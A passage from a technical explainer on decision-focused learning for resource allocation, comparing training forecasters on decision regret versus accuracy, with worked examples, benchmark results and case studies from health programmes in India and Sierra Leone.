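where λ is the value of a little more of the budget. The solution is w₂ = 0.4 and w₃ = 0.6. If person 2's forecast rises by a small amount δ, the same equations show that w₂ rises by δ/2 and w₃ falls by δ/2. The true benefits are 8 and 6, so the true total rises by (8 − 6)/2 = 1 for each unit of δ. Raising person 3's forecast lowers the true total at the same rate. A training step of size 0.2 therefore moves the two forecasts to 7.1 and 6.9, which is the right order.

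Persons 2 and 3 share a place only if their forecasts are within 2γ of each other, so with γ = 0.05 person 3 would get the whole place and the gradient would again be zero. A large γ spreads the places more evenly but moves the training problem further from the real one. Wilder and colleagues prove that the term worsens the objective value by at most γ times the squared diameter of the feasible set, here 0.5 × 4 = 2, and they drop the term after training.

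Computing the gradient takes little extra time once the solver has finished. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) builds quadratic optimisation problems into neural networks as layers. Its solver factorises a matrix in time proportional to the cube of the problem's size, then reuses that factorisation to compute the gradient in time proportional to the square. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues extended the technique to a wider class of convex problems in 2019.

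Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, use the same approach with a model that forecasts the whole distribution of demand. At each training step, the optimiser finds the plan with the lowest expected cost under the forecast. The algorithm then calculates what this plan would have cost under the actual demand, and adjusts the model to lower that cost.

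One test of the method used more than eight years of electricity data. The optimiser had to schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours, with a limit on how fast output could change and a penalty 100 times higher for shortages than for excess. The network trained on this cost did 38.6 percent better than the same network trained on squared error. A network that produced schedules directly, with no optimiser, could not learn to stay within the limit on output changes. In a battery-trading problem, training on the decision was also better on average, by 2 to 102 percent depending on the settings, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

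Wilder and colleagues compared training methods on an advertising problem, where the optimiser chooses 10 of 100 channels to reach as many customers as possible. A customer reached through two channels counts only once, so the total is not a weighted sum, and they differentiated a smoothed version of it. A one-layer network trained on the decision reached 72.6 customers, compared with 45.6 for the same network trained on accuracy, although its squared error was 17 times as large. It greatly overestimated how many customers most channels would reach but closely followed the differences between channels, on which the choice depends. A random forest trained on accuracy did about as well, reaching 72.4 customers, because the features in this synthetic problem were informative enough to recover the true values almost perfectly. In a matching problem with much less informative features, the best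 decision-trained network made 6.15 correct matches and the random forest 3.66.

As with SPO+, the repeated solver runs make this approach slow on large problems. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) computes the gradient faster by projecting the forecast error onto the directions in which the allocation can still move. In the example above, the allocation can only move by shifting the shared place between persons 2 and 3, so the projection removes the errors for persons 1 and 4. The projection requires solving one small linear system, with no further solver runs.

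### Perturbing the forecast

An analyst can also add random noise to the forecast instead of smoothing the optimiser. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues proposed in 2020 to run the solver on many noisy copies of the forecast and average the resulting allocations. Suppose persons 2 and 3 compete for one place with forecasts of 6.9 and 7.1, and the noise in each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5. Person 2 then wins in 39 percent of the runs. If person 2's forecast rises to 7.0, that share rises to 44 percent, so the average allocation responds to a change that would not affect a single run without noise.

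This works with any solver because it uses only the solver's answers, but each gradient takes several runs. With too little noise the average is nearly flat again, and with too much it hardly distinguishes good candidates from bad ones.

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, need only two runs. Let V(ĉ) be the lowest forecast cost of any allocation. If every forecast cost rises by a tiny multiple h of the true cost, the chosen allocation stays the same, and V rises by h times that allocation's true cost. The true cost of a decision is therefore the slope of V in the direction of c. Comparing V on either side of the forecast gives an estimate of that slope, which serves as the training loss:

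loss = [V(ĉ + hc) − V(ĉ − hc)] / 2h

gradient = [w*(ĉ + hc) − w*(ĉ − hc)] / 2h

In the two-route example from the previous section, the true costs are (1, 2) and the forecast of (1.5, 1.4) leads to the wrong route. With h = 0.5, the solver chooses route 1 when run on (2, 2.4) and route 2 when run on (1, 0.4). The gradient is (1, −1), and a step of size 0.1 changes the forecast to (1.4, 1.5), which leads to the right route.

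A smaller h brings the loss closer to the true cost, but it also makes the loss flat over more of its range. If the forecast were (3, 1), both runs would return route 2 and the gradient would be zero, so training would not correct the model's large error, whereas SPO+ would. The loss that uses h is also not convex, and finding its minimum is NP-hard in the worst case.

In exchange, Gupta and Huang prove a guarantee that SPO+ lacks. As the data grow and h shrinks, minimising their loss leads to the lowest regret achievable within the chosen model family, even if that family can't represent the true relationship. The proof assumes that the model's forecasts are spread smoothly, without concentrating at single points. For feasible sets with flat sides and corners, the bound on excess regret shrinks roughly like 1/√n. A one-sided version of the loss, which compares V(ĉ + hc) with V(ĉ), matches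 a 2019 method by Pogančić and colleagues. This version makes decisions look better than they are, which may explain the method's weak results in some comparisons.

Gradients based on decisions can be small and erratic even when they aren't zero. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) therefore combines them with the gradient of an ordinary accuracy loss. Early in training, each step points halfway between the two directions, and later steps turn towards the decision gradient.

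### Learning a loss that imitates regret

A third approach runs the solver only before training. Shah, Wang and colleagues proposed *locally optimised decision losses* in 2022. For each past case, the analyst generates trial forecasts close to the truth and computes the regret of each. The analyst then fits a simple function of the forecast errors to those regrets and uses that function as the loss for training the model.

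For the true benefits of 10, 8, 6 and 3, suppose the trial forecasts move one person's benefit up or down by 3 and leave the others correct. Only two of these eight trials cause any regret, namely lowering person 2's forecast to 5 and raising person 3's to 9, and each causes a regret of 2. The weighted squared error that fits the eight results best is

(1/9) × (error for person 2)² + (1/9) × (error for person 3)².

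Separate weights for overestimates and underestimates would fit better, with 2/9 for underestimating person 2, 2/9 for overestimating person 3 and zero for everything else.

The fitted loss is reliable only near the trial forecasts. Here it does not depend on the forecast for person 4, although a forecast of 9 would cause a regret of 5. Trials with larger errors would reveal this but require more solver runs. Fitting a separate function for every case also takes a lot of computation, so Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues (2023) and Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) fit a single loss for all cases.

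### Reweighting the training data

Random forests don't learn by gradient descent, so none of these gradients can train one directly. In Sierra Leone, Chung and colleagues wanted to use a forest because it coped well with short, patchy clinic records. They used a Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by a straight line near one point, to turn unmet demand into a weight for each past observation:

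weight = (change in unmet demand per box delivered) × (change in boxes delivered per box of forecast).

The forest then trains on the sum of |weight| × |forecast error|. The absolute values stop forecasts that are too high from cancelling out ones that are too low.

Suppose two clinics each need 100 boxes. One has 150 in stock, the other has 20, and the agency has enough boxes for both. If the forecast for the well-stocked clinic drops from 100 to 99, its delivery stays at zero, so its observation gets a weight of 0. If the forecast for the other clinic drops to 99, its delivery falls from 80 boxes to 79 and one patient goes without, so its observation gets a weight of 1. With these weights, a simple model can mainly fit demand at the clinics that need deliveries.

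The solver runs only once, to compute the weights, and any model that accepts weighted observations can use them. One forest covered 1,040 health facilities and eight medicines, with 136,765 past observations. Two other decision-focused methods were too slow for this data set. One had not finished after two days, and the other completed only three passes through the data in several hours. Chung and colleagues tested their method on past demand from a month they had kept out of training. It left 11 percent of demand unmet at ten facilities with small allocations, compared with 17 percent for an unweighted forest. At ten facilities with large allocations, the figures were 13 and 18 percent.

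The weights describe only small errors around the true demand, and they treat forecasts that are too high the same as forecasts that are too low. The method also needs a problem in which small errors affect the decision. When a programme chooses two people out of four, a small error doesn't change who is chosen, so every weight would be zero.

### Repeated allocation and the Whittle index

ARMMAN chooses which mothers to call each week, and a call can affect whether a mother listens to the automated messages for months afterwards. Researchers call this a *restless bandit* problem. Each person is in a *state*, here listening or not listening, and can change state whether or not the programme acts. Finding the best joint plan is infeasible for large groups because the number of combined states doubles with each extra person.

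In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed scoring each person separately. If the programme received a payment, m, every time it did not call a particular mother, her *Whittle index* would be the smallest payment that made not calling her as good as calling her. The programme computes the index for everyone and calls the K people with the highest indices.

To calculate it, let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, such as 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, and let β be a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The two options are worth

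not calling: m + R(s) + β × (expected future value without a call)

calling: R(s) + β × (expected future value after a call).

The future values assume the best choice in every later week, with the same payment available.

For a mother who is not listening, let p be the chance that she starts listening without a call and a the chance that she starts after one. Let q be the chance that a mother who is listening continues to do so. If calls make no difference to mothers who already listen, the index of a mother who doesn't is

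β(a − p) / (1 − β(q − p)).

With β = 0.9, consider two such mothers:

| | Starts without a call (p) | Starts after a call (a) | Keeps listening (q) | Whittle index | Index if the forecast of q is 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Mother B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

A call is more likely to work for mother A, but mother B has the higher index because she keeps listening for much longer. The same error in q changes B's index more than four times as much as A's, and training for accuracy doesn't account for that difference.

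*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) trains the forecaster through the index. Finding the index by an ordinary search also gives the best action in each state. With those actions fixed, the value equations become linear, and differentiating them shows how the index changes with each forecast probability. Picking the top K people has no useful slope, so training uses a soft version that gives each person a probability of being called. The algorithm scores the resulting policy on past records with a form of inverse probability weighting, and adjusts the forecaster to raise the score.

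Each step takes time proportional to the number of people. Earlier decision-focused methods, which treated everyone's states jointly, were about 100 times slower with 20 people and failed with 30.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on records from an earlier ARMMAN study that had called mothers in a fixed rotation. The task was to choose 18 of 639 mothers to call each week for seven weeks. A model trained for accuracy led to about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, and it did no better than choosing mothers at random. The decision-trained model led to about 50 more than making no calls. These are estimates from the records, and a later section covers the field results.

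The approach assumes that one person's behaviour does not affect another's. It also requires *indexability*, meaning that raising the payment for not calling never makes calling the better option.

*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) covers a single system with many states, such as a warehouse with many possible stock levels. It rewrites the repeated decision problem as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the system visits each state and takes each action there. Differentiating this program requires a matrix with one row per state, instead of one per combination of state and action. On a stock-ordering problem with 36 states and 31 actions, training was about 8 times as fast as with the older method. With 101 states, merging similar states into 30 groups made training about 40 times as fast and gave the lowest regret. On the smaller problem,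 regret improved only modestly over two-stage training.

### Solver runs and the common yardstick

Solving the allocation problem usually takes most of the training time. With 1,000 past cases and 100 passes through them, the number of solver runs would be as follows:

| Method | What the solver must supply | Solver runs |
|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | The best allocation | 101,000 |
| Optimality conditions | The best allocation and the value of relaxing each constraint | 100,000 |
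| Perturbed forecasts, 10 draws each | The best allocation | 1,000,000 |
| Directional gradients | The best allocation | 200,000 |
| Learned loss, 50 trial forecasts per case | The best allocation | 51,000, all before training |
| Reweighting | The best allocation and how it responds to the forecast | 1,000, all before training |

If a run takes a hundredth of a second, 100,000 runs take about 17 minutes. If it takes a minute, they take 69 days.

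Researchers usually compare methods on shared test problems. The survey by Mandi and colleagues includes such a benchmark, and Tang and Khalil's open-source library PyEPO implements several methods. No method is best on every problem. In *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition*, Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues (2026) found that SPO+ and IMLE, a perturbation method, each beat the other on some problems, in line with the survey's results. A separate study that Gupta and Huang cite found that SPO+ and the Fenchel–Young loss, which is also based on perturbed forecasts, were best or close to best on every benchmark.

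The benchmark problems are small. In the survey's knapsack problem, the optimiser chooses among at most 45 items under a single weight limit, so the results are weak evidence of which methods remain practical for a national programme.

### Training without a solver

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid solver runs completely for linear problems. They start from the scaling properties of regret described earlier: it doesn't depend on the length of the forecast vector, and it grows in proportion to the true costs. The model should therefore learn the direction of the cost vector, and cases with larger costs should count for more. Their loss is

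‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖².

A past case with costs of (3, 4) has length 5, so its target is (0.6, 0.8) and its weight is 5. A case with costs of (0.3, 0.4) has the same target and a weight of 0.5. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the forecasts point in the same direction as the conditional mean, which is all the optimiser needs.

On the 5×5 road network with 40 roads, training was 4 to 100 times as fast as with the decision-focused methods Wan and Liu used for comparison. Regret was lower than with those methods when the linear model was nearly right and similar when it was badly misspecified. The time saved should grow with harder allocation problems, because training doesn't use the solver. But the loss also doesn't depend on the feasible set, so it would train the same model whether the budget paid for 20 places or 200, and training can't be focused on people near a particular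 cut-off.

Two other fast methods, CaVE and LAVA, do use the feasible set but run the solver only once per past case, to find the best allocation. CaVE then trains the forecast to fall inside that allocation's cone, while LAVA compares the allocation with the neighbouring corners of the feasible set.

### Splitting a hard problem into easier ones

Eilles-Chan Way and colleagues keep the solver but give it an easier problem. Suppose a van has a weight limit and a volume limit. *Lagrangian decomposition* makes two copies of the loading decision, one that must meet the weight limit and one that must meet the volume limit, and penalises any disagreement between them. The penalties adjust the items' values, so a bulky item becomes less attractive even in the copy without the volume limit. The solver can then handle each copy separately, with only one limit.

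Finding good penalties is slow, so the researchers compute them once for each past case from the true values and keep them fixed. Each training step then solves a single problem with one constraint. They tested the method on knapsack problems with 10 constraints and up to 300 items, using a linear model and 200 training cases. They report regret as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Training method | Regret, 100 items | Regret, 200 items | Regret, 300 items | Seconds to reach the best model, 300 items |
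|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.80 | 5.52 | 6.77 | 387 |
| CaVE | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.47 | 182 |
| SPO+ on the full problem | 3.05 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 1,904 |
| SPO+ keeping the same limit throughout | 2.89 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 107 |
| SPO+ with a random limit on each pass | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2,485 |

The times probably leave out computing the penalties. With 200 items, that step took 4,218 seconds on one processor core and 462 seconds on ten. When the researchers gave every method the same total time, including this step, their best versions still had lower regret on the largest problems.

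Decomposition doesn't always help. On a portfolio problem with 400 assets, it raised the regret of SPO+ from 2.1 percent to 16.8 percent, while squared error had a regret of 2.3 percent. Replacing the solver with an exact formula for the decomposed problem brought regret down to 2.0 percent, but few allocation problems have such a formula.

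## When training for the decision beats training for accuracy

Decision-focused learning does not always beat two-stage training. On one of the scheduling problems described earlier, ordinary regression had the lowest regret, and on the simulated road network the two approaches did equally well when the linear model was nearly right. Which approach does better depends mainly on how far the forecasting model's form is from the true relationship and on how much data there is.

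### When the model cannot represent the truth

Suppose a patient's benefit from a treatment is x², where x is a severity score spread evenly from 0 to 6, and each treatment costs 9 in the same units. The programme should treat everyone whose severity is above 3. Its forecaster is a straight line, which cannot represent x². With unlimited data, least squares gives the line 6x − 6, which exceeds 9 when severity is above 2.5. The programme then treats patients with severity between 2.5 and 3, whose benefit is less than the cost. Its regret, the average loss compared with the best decisions, is 0.118 per patient. Training on regret instead leads to a line that crosses 9 at a severity of 3, such as 3x, and reduces the regret to zero.

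Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a general version for nonlinear costs. As the amount of data grows, the regret of each approach converges to a constant, which is never higher for decision-focused learning than for two-stage training. This is because both approaches choose from the same family of models, but two-stage training ends up with the model that fits the data best, while decision-focused learning ends up with the one that has the lowest expected cost.

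Even the lowest decision loss within a model family may be high. If only patients with severity between 2 and 4 gained more than the treatment cost, no straight-line forecast would select the right patients, because a line crosses the cost only once. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2024) calls this harder case, in which the family contains neither the true relationship nor the best decision rule, "misspecified".

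### When the model can represent the truth

With a well-specified model, both approaches reach the right decision given enough data, so the question is how much data each needs. In the earlier stocking example, demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, each unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. The best order is the 75th percentile of demand, about 113.5. Suppose the seller knows everything except the mean and has n days of past demand.

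Two-stage training averages past demand to estimate the mean, then adds 13.5 to set the order. Decision-focused learning picks the mean whose order would have cost least on the past days, and that order is the 75th percentile of recorded demand. In large samples, this percentile has 1.86 times the variance of the average here, so the regret is also 1.86 times as large. With 100 past days, the average regret is about 0.13 for two-stage training and 0.24 for decision-focused learning. If shortages cost enough to make the 98th percentile the target, the ratio is about 8.4.

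Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, in large samples, two-stage training is no more likely than decision-focused learning to exceed any given level of regret, so its average regret is no higher either. The proof assumes a smooth problem with a single best plan and a well-specified model. Near the best plan, regret is roughly quadratic in the error of the fitted parameters. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, picks the parameters that make the past data most probable, and the Cramér–Rao bound implies that no comparable method has a smaller error variance in large samples. The result extends to problems with constraints and with features.

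In linear problems the decision jumps from one option to another instead of shifting smoothly, and the difference in speed can be larger. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a one-parameter example. The decision is either −1 or 1, and the cost is the decision multiplied by an uncertain amount. That amount averages x, a known feature spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the right decision is −1 when x is positive and 1 when it is negative. The learner knows that the average has the form x − θ but not that θ is zero. An estimate of t for θ moves the cut-off from 0 to t and causes an average regret of t²/2.

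Two-stage training estimates θ by averaging x minus the recorded amount over all n past cases. If the noise has variance σ², the average regret is σ²/(2n), or 0.005 when n = 100 and σ = 1.

Decision-focused learning picks the cut-off with the lowest total cost over the n past cases. Moving the cut-off from 0 to θ should raise that total by nθ²/2. But the move changes the decision in only about nθ/2 cases, and noise in those cases shifts the total by about √(nθ). Noise can therefore hide the extra cost of a wrong cut-off until nθ² is larger than √(nθ), which happens when θ is about n^(−1/3). The regret is then about n^(−2/3). In simulations with 32 to 2,048 cases, Hu and colleagues found that regret shrank like n^(−1.02) for two-stage training and n^(−0.67) for decision-focused learning.

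The slower method ignores much of the data. A past case far from the cut-off helps estimate θ by averaging, but it doesn't help compare two nearby cut-offs. Liu makes the more general point that turning forecasts into decisions filters out information, which helps a misspecified model fit what matters but makes a well-specified one learn more slowly.

The general rates depend on how common near-ties are, meaning values of x for which the best allocation and the next best have almost the same average cost. Hu and colleagues show that if the share of cases with a cost difference below a small δ shrinks like δ^a, regret shrinks like n^(−(1+a)/2) for two-stage training and n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)) for decision-focused learning, apart from logarithmic factors. With a smooth spread of features and a linear relationship, a is 1.

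| Value of a | Two-stage regret | Decision-focused regret | Data needed to cut two-stage regret to a tenth | Data needed to cut decision-focused regret to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (near-ties may be very common) | 1/n^(1/2) | 1/n^(1/2) | 100 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1 | 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 (near-ties are rare) | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/n^(3/4) | 4.6 times | 22 times |

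These rates require a family of limited complexity that contains the true conditional mean. The two-stage rate also requires that a model with a small average error has no large error at any x, and the decision-focused rate requires that exact ties almost never occur. Hu and colleagues prove that the slower rate is the best possible for any method that uses only what the family implies about decisions. Their decision-focused method minimises regret exactly, which is rarely feasible, so the rates do not directly cover SPO+.

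### When the model is nearly right

Suppose the seller's model assumes a standard deviation of 20 but the true figure is 22. With unlimited data, two-stage training orders 113.5 when the best order is 114.8, which leaves a permanent regret of about 0.05. Decision-focused learning has no permanent regret, but its order is noisier, so two-stage training has the lower average regret until the seller has about 230 days of data. If the true standard deviation is 40, two-stage training has a permanent regret of about 3.1, and decision-focused learning has the lower average regret almost from the start.

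*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the model's error shrinks as the data grow. If the error shrinks faster than sampling noise, which falls like 1/√n, two-stage training has the lowest regret. If it shrinks more slowly, two-stage training has the highest. When both shrink at the same rate, two-stage training has more bias and decision-focused learning has more variance, so either can have lower regret.

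Some model errors don't make the decision worse. In the stocking example, two-stage training sets the order from average demand, but the right order is the 75th percentile. If true demand differs slightly from the assumed shape in a way that moves both by the same amount, two-stage training still finds the right order. Lan and colleagues give a general condition of this kind.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely decision-focused learning and two-stage training are to exceed a given regret with a fixed amount of data. Decision-focused learning is better when the model is badly misspecified. When the model is slightly misspecified, the better method can depend on the regret level. Decision-focused learning is far more likely to get below the regret at which two-stage training settles, but two-stage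 training can be better at avoiding very large regrets. A programme that mainly needs to avoid disasters might therefore choose two-stage training even though its typical result is worse.

Hu and colleagues also compared least squares with SPO+ on a 5×5 road network, with 50 to 1,000 past cases and road costs that were fifth-degree polynomials of five features. They used three kinds of forecaster:

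- A linear model that included every polynomial term in the true relationship. Least squares had the lower regret.
- A linear model of the five raw features. SPO+ had the lower regret, though it was still high.
- A flexible kernel method, which forecasts from similar past cases. Least squares did almost as well as with the correct model, and SPO+ did worse.

They take this as a reason to use a flexible forecaster trained for accuracy. The original SPO+ experiments, on a network of the same size, give that advice less support, because random forests needed 5,000 cases to match a linear model trained on SPO+. Kernel methods fit smooth polynomials better than forests do, which may explain part of the difference. A programme can't know in advance which flexible method will suit its data, so it has to compare them on held-out cases.

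### A test with two groups of patients

Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, compared the approaches on allocating care between two groups. They used 48,784 patient records released with the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, of which 11.4 percent belonged to Black patients. The records don't show what a patient would gain from extra care, so Wang and Chen constructed a benefit for each patient, weighting the number of chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs equally. The forecasting model predicted this benefit from 147 other features. Each allocation problem had 5,000 patients and a budget equal to 30 percent of the cost of giving every patient one unit of care.

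Patients could receive any amount of care, and the optimiser did not simply maximise total benefit. It maximised *α-fairness*, which in its basic form is

Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α),

where uᵢ is patient i's benefit per unit multiplied by the units received. With α = 0 this is the total benefit, and larger values of α give more weight to the people who gain least. At α = 2, the setting of the main results, the objective is −Σ 1/uᵢ. If two patients cost the same and would gain 4 and 1 per unit, they get one third and two thirds of the budget, and gain 1.33 and 0.67. Everyone gets something, so a forecast error changes the amounts a little and doesn't push anybody across a cut-off.

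Wang and Chen apply this formula first within each group and then across groups. The main results use α = 2, where this two-level version is identical to the basic one, so the optimiser did not account for race. Regret is how far this objective falls short of its best possible value, as a share of that value.

They measured fairness in the forecasts separately. They calculated each group's mean squared error and defined the *disparity* as the average distance of these errors from their midpoint, which for two groups is half the difference between them. Osei calculated the gap in true benefit between groups, which is different from both measures.

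The table shows averages over five training runs, where the network is the largest of three forecasters.

| Training objective | Regret, linear model | Regret, network | Mean squared error, network | Disparity, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (two-stage) | 0.193 | 0.139 | 118.9 | 21.2 |
| Squared error and disparity | 0.179 | 0.142 | 122.6 | 20.6 |
| Regret | 0.229 | 0.129 | 270.3 | 71.0 |
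| Regret and disparity | 0.132 | 0.129 | 144.5 | 27.2 |
| Regret and squared error | 0.130 | 0.129 | 129.5 | 27.3 |
| All three | 0.131 | 0.130 | 126.8 | 25.3 |

The best decision-focused method cut regret by 32.6 percent with the linear model, 16.8 percent with a small network and 7.2 percent with the largest. This fits the theory, since a larger network is less misspecified. The 16.8 percent figure is rough, because two-stage regret for the small network varied a lot between runs.

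With the linear model, training on regret alone did worse than two-stage training. Adding squared error to the objective produced a better linear model, with a regret of 0.130, which did about as well as the largest network. Training on regret alone probably failed to find that model because regret is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. The squared-error term seems to have guided it toward a better one.

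With the largest network, training on regret alone produced the lowest regret but a disparity of 71.0. Adding a fairness term cut the disparity to 27.2 without increasing regret. Adding an ordinary squared-error term cut it to 27.3, so in this test the reduction did not depend on a term that accounts for groups. Two-stage training still had a smaller disparity.

In a second test, on synthetic data, Wang and Chen divided three resources among 200 recipients in two groups. They could raise the imbalance between the groups from 0 to 0.8 by shifting one group's benefits and making them noisier. At an imbalance of 0.6, adding the fairness term to regret lowered disparity from 0.176 to 0.102, while adding squared error instead lowered it only to 0.150. Regret was 0.215 for two-stage training and 0.209 for the best decision-focused method, a small difference compared with the standard deviation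 of about 0.05 between runs.

The advantage in regret also disappeared in both tests when α was 0.5 or 1.5, and some decision-focused methods then did worse than two-stage training. With a single resource and α = 1, the best plan spends the same amount on every patient whatever the forecasts. Near that value, forecast errors therefore cause little regret for decision-focused learning to reduce. The 32.6 percent figure applies to one objective and one constructed benefit.

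### A test on investment funds

Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, tested SPO+ on real prices of US exchange-traded funds from 2016 to 2024. Each month they trained a linear model on the previous 12 months, used its return forecasts to choose a portfolio, and held that portfolio for a month. They charged every strategy a fee of 0.5 percent of the amount traded. The *Sharpe ratio* measures return relative to how much the return fluctuates.

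| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 9.00% | 0.659 | 30.2% |
| SPO+ | 14.05% | 0.785 | 28.7% |
| SPO+ with the fee in the objective | 10.54% | 0.715 | 28.5% |
| SPO+ with the fee and a penalty on large holdings | 7.69% | 0.550 | 30.2% |
| SPO+ trained against 1% forecast errors | 9.67% | 0.688 | 27.8% |
| SPO+ trained against 10% forecast errors | 8.09% | 0.595 | 29.6% |

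Plain SPO+ did best, but two of the five versions had lower returns and lower Sharpe ratios than two-stage training. Two neural networks that set the portfolio directly, without an optimiser, did even worse. The ranking also changed from year to year. SPO+ with the fee returned 46.9 percent in 2020, compared with 20.6 percent for two-stage training, but only 7.7 percent in 2024, compared with 15.1 percent.

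Nine years is a short record for comparing investment strategies. The standard error of a single Sharpe ratio over that period is about a third, so a difference of 0.126 could easily be luck. Plain SPO+ also took more risk, since its returns fluctuated more and nothing in its objective prevented it from putting most of the money into one fund.

### When the budget or the objective changes

A forecaster that leads to good decisions at one price or budget may lead to bad ones at another. In the severity example, the line 3x gives perfect decisions when the treatment costs 9. The table gives the average regret per patient if the price falls to 4 or rises to 16 and the programme keeps the same forecaster.

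| Forecast | Price 4 | Price 9 | Price 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x − 6 (least squares) | 0.035 | 0.118 | 0.072 |
| 3x (one of the lines with no regret at a price of 9) | 0.132 | 0 | 1.317 |
| 6x − 9 (the most accurate line with no regret at 9) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.019 |

At a price of 16, the programme should treat everyone with severity above 4. Using 3x, it treats only those above 5.3. Both 3x and 6x − 9 cross 9 at the correct severity, so they have the same regret at a price of 9, and training on that regret alone doesn't favour 6x − 9, the line that also works at other prices. Adding a small squared-error term to the training objective would select 6x − 9, which in this example beats least squares at all three prices.

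Training for accuracy targets the conditional mean, which works for any budget in a linear problem but is wrong for a stocking problem, and a misspecified model doesn't learn it exactly. A programme with one stable budget and a fast solver can instead train for the decision and retrain whenever the budget changes. That is harder for a ministry comparing twenty possible budgets before choosing one, because it would need twenty forecasters, and differences between their predicted totals would partly reflect differences in training. Wang and Chen used the same 30 percent budget rule in training and testing, so their results don't show how well any of their forecasters would transfer to other budgets.

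A model trained on regret may also produce numbers that do not make sense as forecasts. In Wang and Chen's test, the largest network trained on regret alone had a mean squared error of 270.3. Forecasting the same average benefit for every patient gave a lower error, 249.3, but more than twice the regret, at 0.279. One reason for the network's high error is that training on regret does not determine the scale of the forecasts. A doctor who read such a number as the patient's expected benefit would be misled. Training on regret and squared error together reduced the error to 129.5, close to the 118.9 of two-stage training, without increasing regret.

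Hu and colleagues consider readable forecasts crucial because most optimisation tools advise a person who makes the final decision. That person can question a forecast, or ask what would follow if a constraint changed. Hu and colleagues also argue that the need for readability can favour training for the decision. If people need to see how the inputs lead to the output, a very simple model, such as a shallow decision tree, may be preferable. Such a model is almost certainly misspecified, and training on the decision finds the version of it with the lowest regret.

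### Forecasts that serve many decision-makers

*Decision calibration* aims to produce forecasts that decision-makers with different costs or budgets can all trust. Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) for forecasts of the probabilities of several possible outcomes. Ordinary calibration means, for example, that about 30 percent of patients with a forecast risk of 30 percent fall ill. Full calibration requires forecasts to match observed frequencies in this way for every possible vector of forecasts. With ten forecasts, each rounded to one of ten levels, there are ten billion vectors to check.

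Decision calibration checks only what affects a decision. For a linear allocation problem, the condition is that over all the cases in which the optimiser picks a particular allocation, the average forecast equals the average true benefit. With ten candidates and one place, that takes 100 averages. Write φ for any rule that replaces each chosen allocation with some other one. Then

average of V·w(v̂) = average of v̂·w(v̂) ≥ average of v̂·φ(w(v̂)) = average of V·φ(w(v̂)).

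The two equalities follow from the condition, and the inequality holds because the optimiser picks the best allocation for the forecast. The first equality means that the forecast total for the chosen allocation is right on average, so there is no optimiser's curse. The whole chain means that replacing one allocation with another every time the optimiser chose it would not have done better. To cover another budget, the analyst adds the same checks for the allocations chosen under that budget, and everyone still uses the same forecasts.

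Zhao and colleagues prove that the data required grow polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of options, and they give an algorithm that adjusts an existing forecaster until it meets the condition. They tested it on image classification, including photographs of skin lesions, but not on budgets. Budgets are harder because a programme choosing, say, 20 clinics out of 100 has far too many possible allocations to check. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to very large sets of decisions. In a linear problem, it is enough to check that each clinic's forecasts are right on average over all months and over the months in which it gets a place. If these 200 averages are right, no fixed list of 20 clinics would have done better.

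Calibration removes systematic errors from the forecasts a programme acts on, but it does not guarantee low regret, because a calibrated forecaster may still fail to tell patients apart. In the severity example, the average benefit is 12. A forecaster that gives 12 for every patient passes the calibration check at any price, because the programme then treats either everyone or no one, and 12 is the correct average in both cases. At a price of 9, the programme treats everyone and has a regret of 3 per patient, about 25 times that of the least-squares line.

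For yes-or-no outcomes, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee in *Omnipredictors* (2021). They build one forecaster that, after a simple adjustment for each decision-maker's costs, does almost as well as the best model in a chosen family trained for those costs. Decision-focused learning gives a misspecified model this benefit for one objective at a time. The single forecaster has to be calibrated within a large collection of overlapping subgroups, which takes more data than an ordinary regression, and it is usually more complicated than any model in the chosen family.

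## Results from deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations or past records. But ARMMAN in India and the National Medical Supplies Agency in Sierra Leone have used predict-then-optimize in their everyday work, and researchers have measured the results. The gains could come from decision-focused learning, from better forecasts that could also help under two-stage training, or from replacing a rota or spreadsheet with any optimiser.

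### Calls to mothers in India

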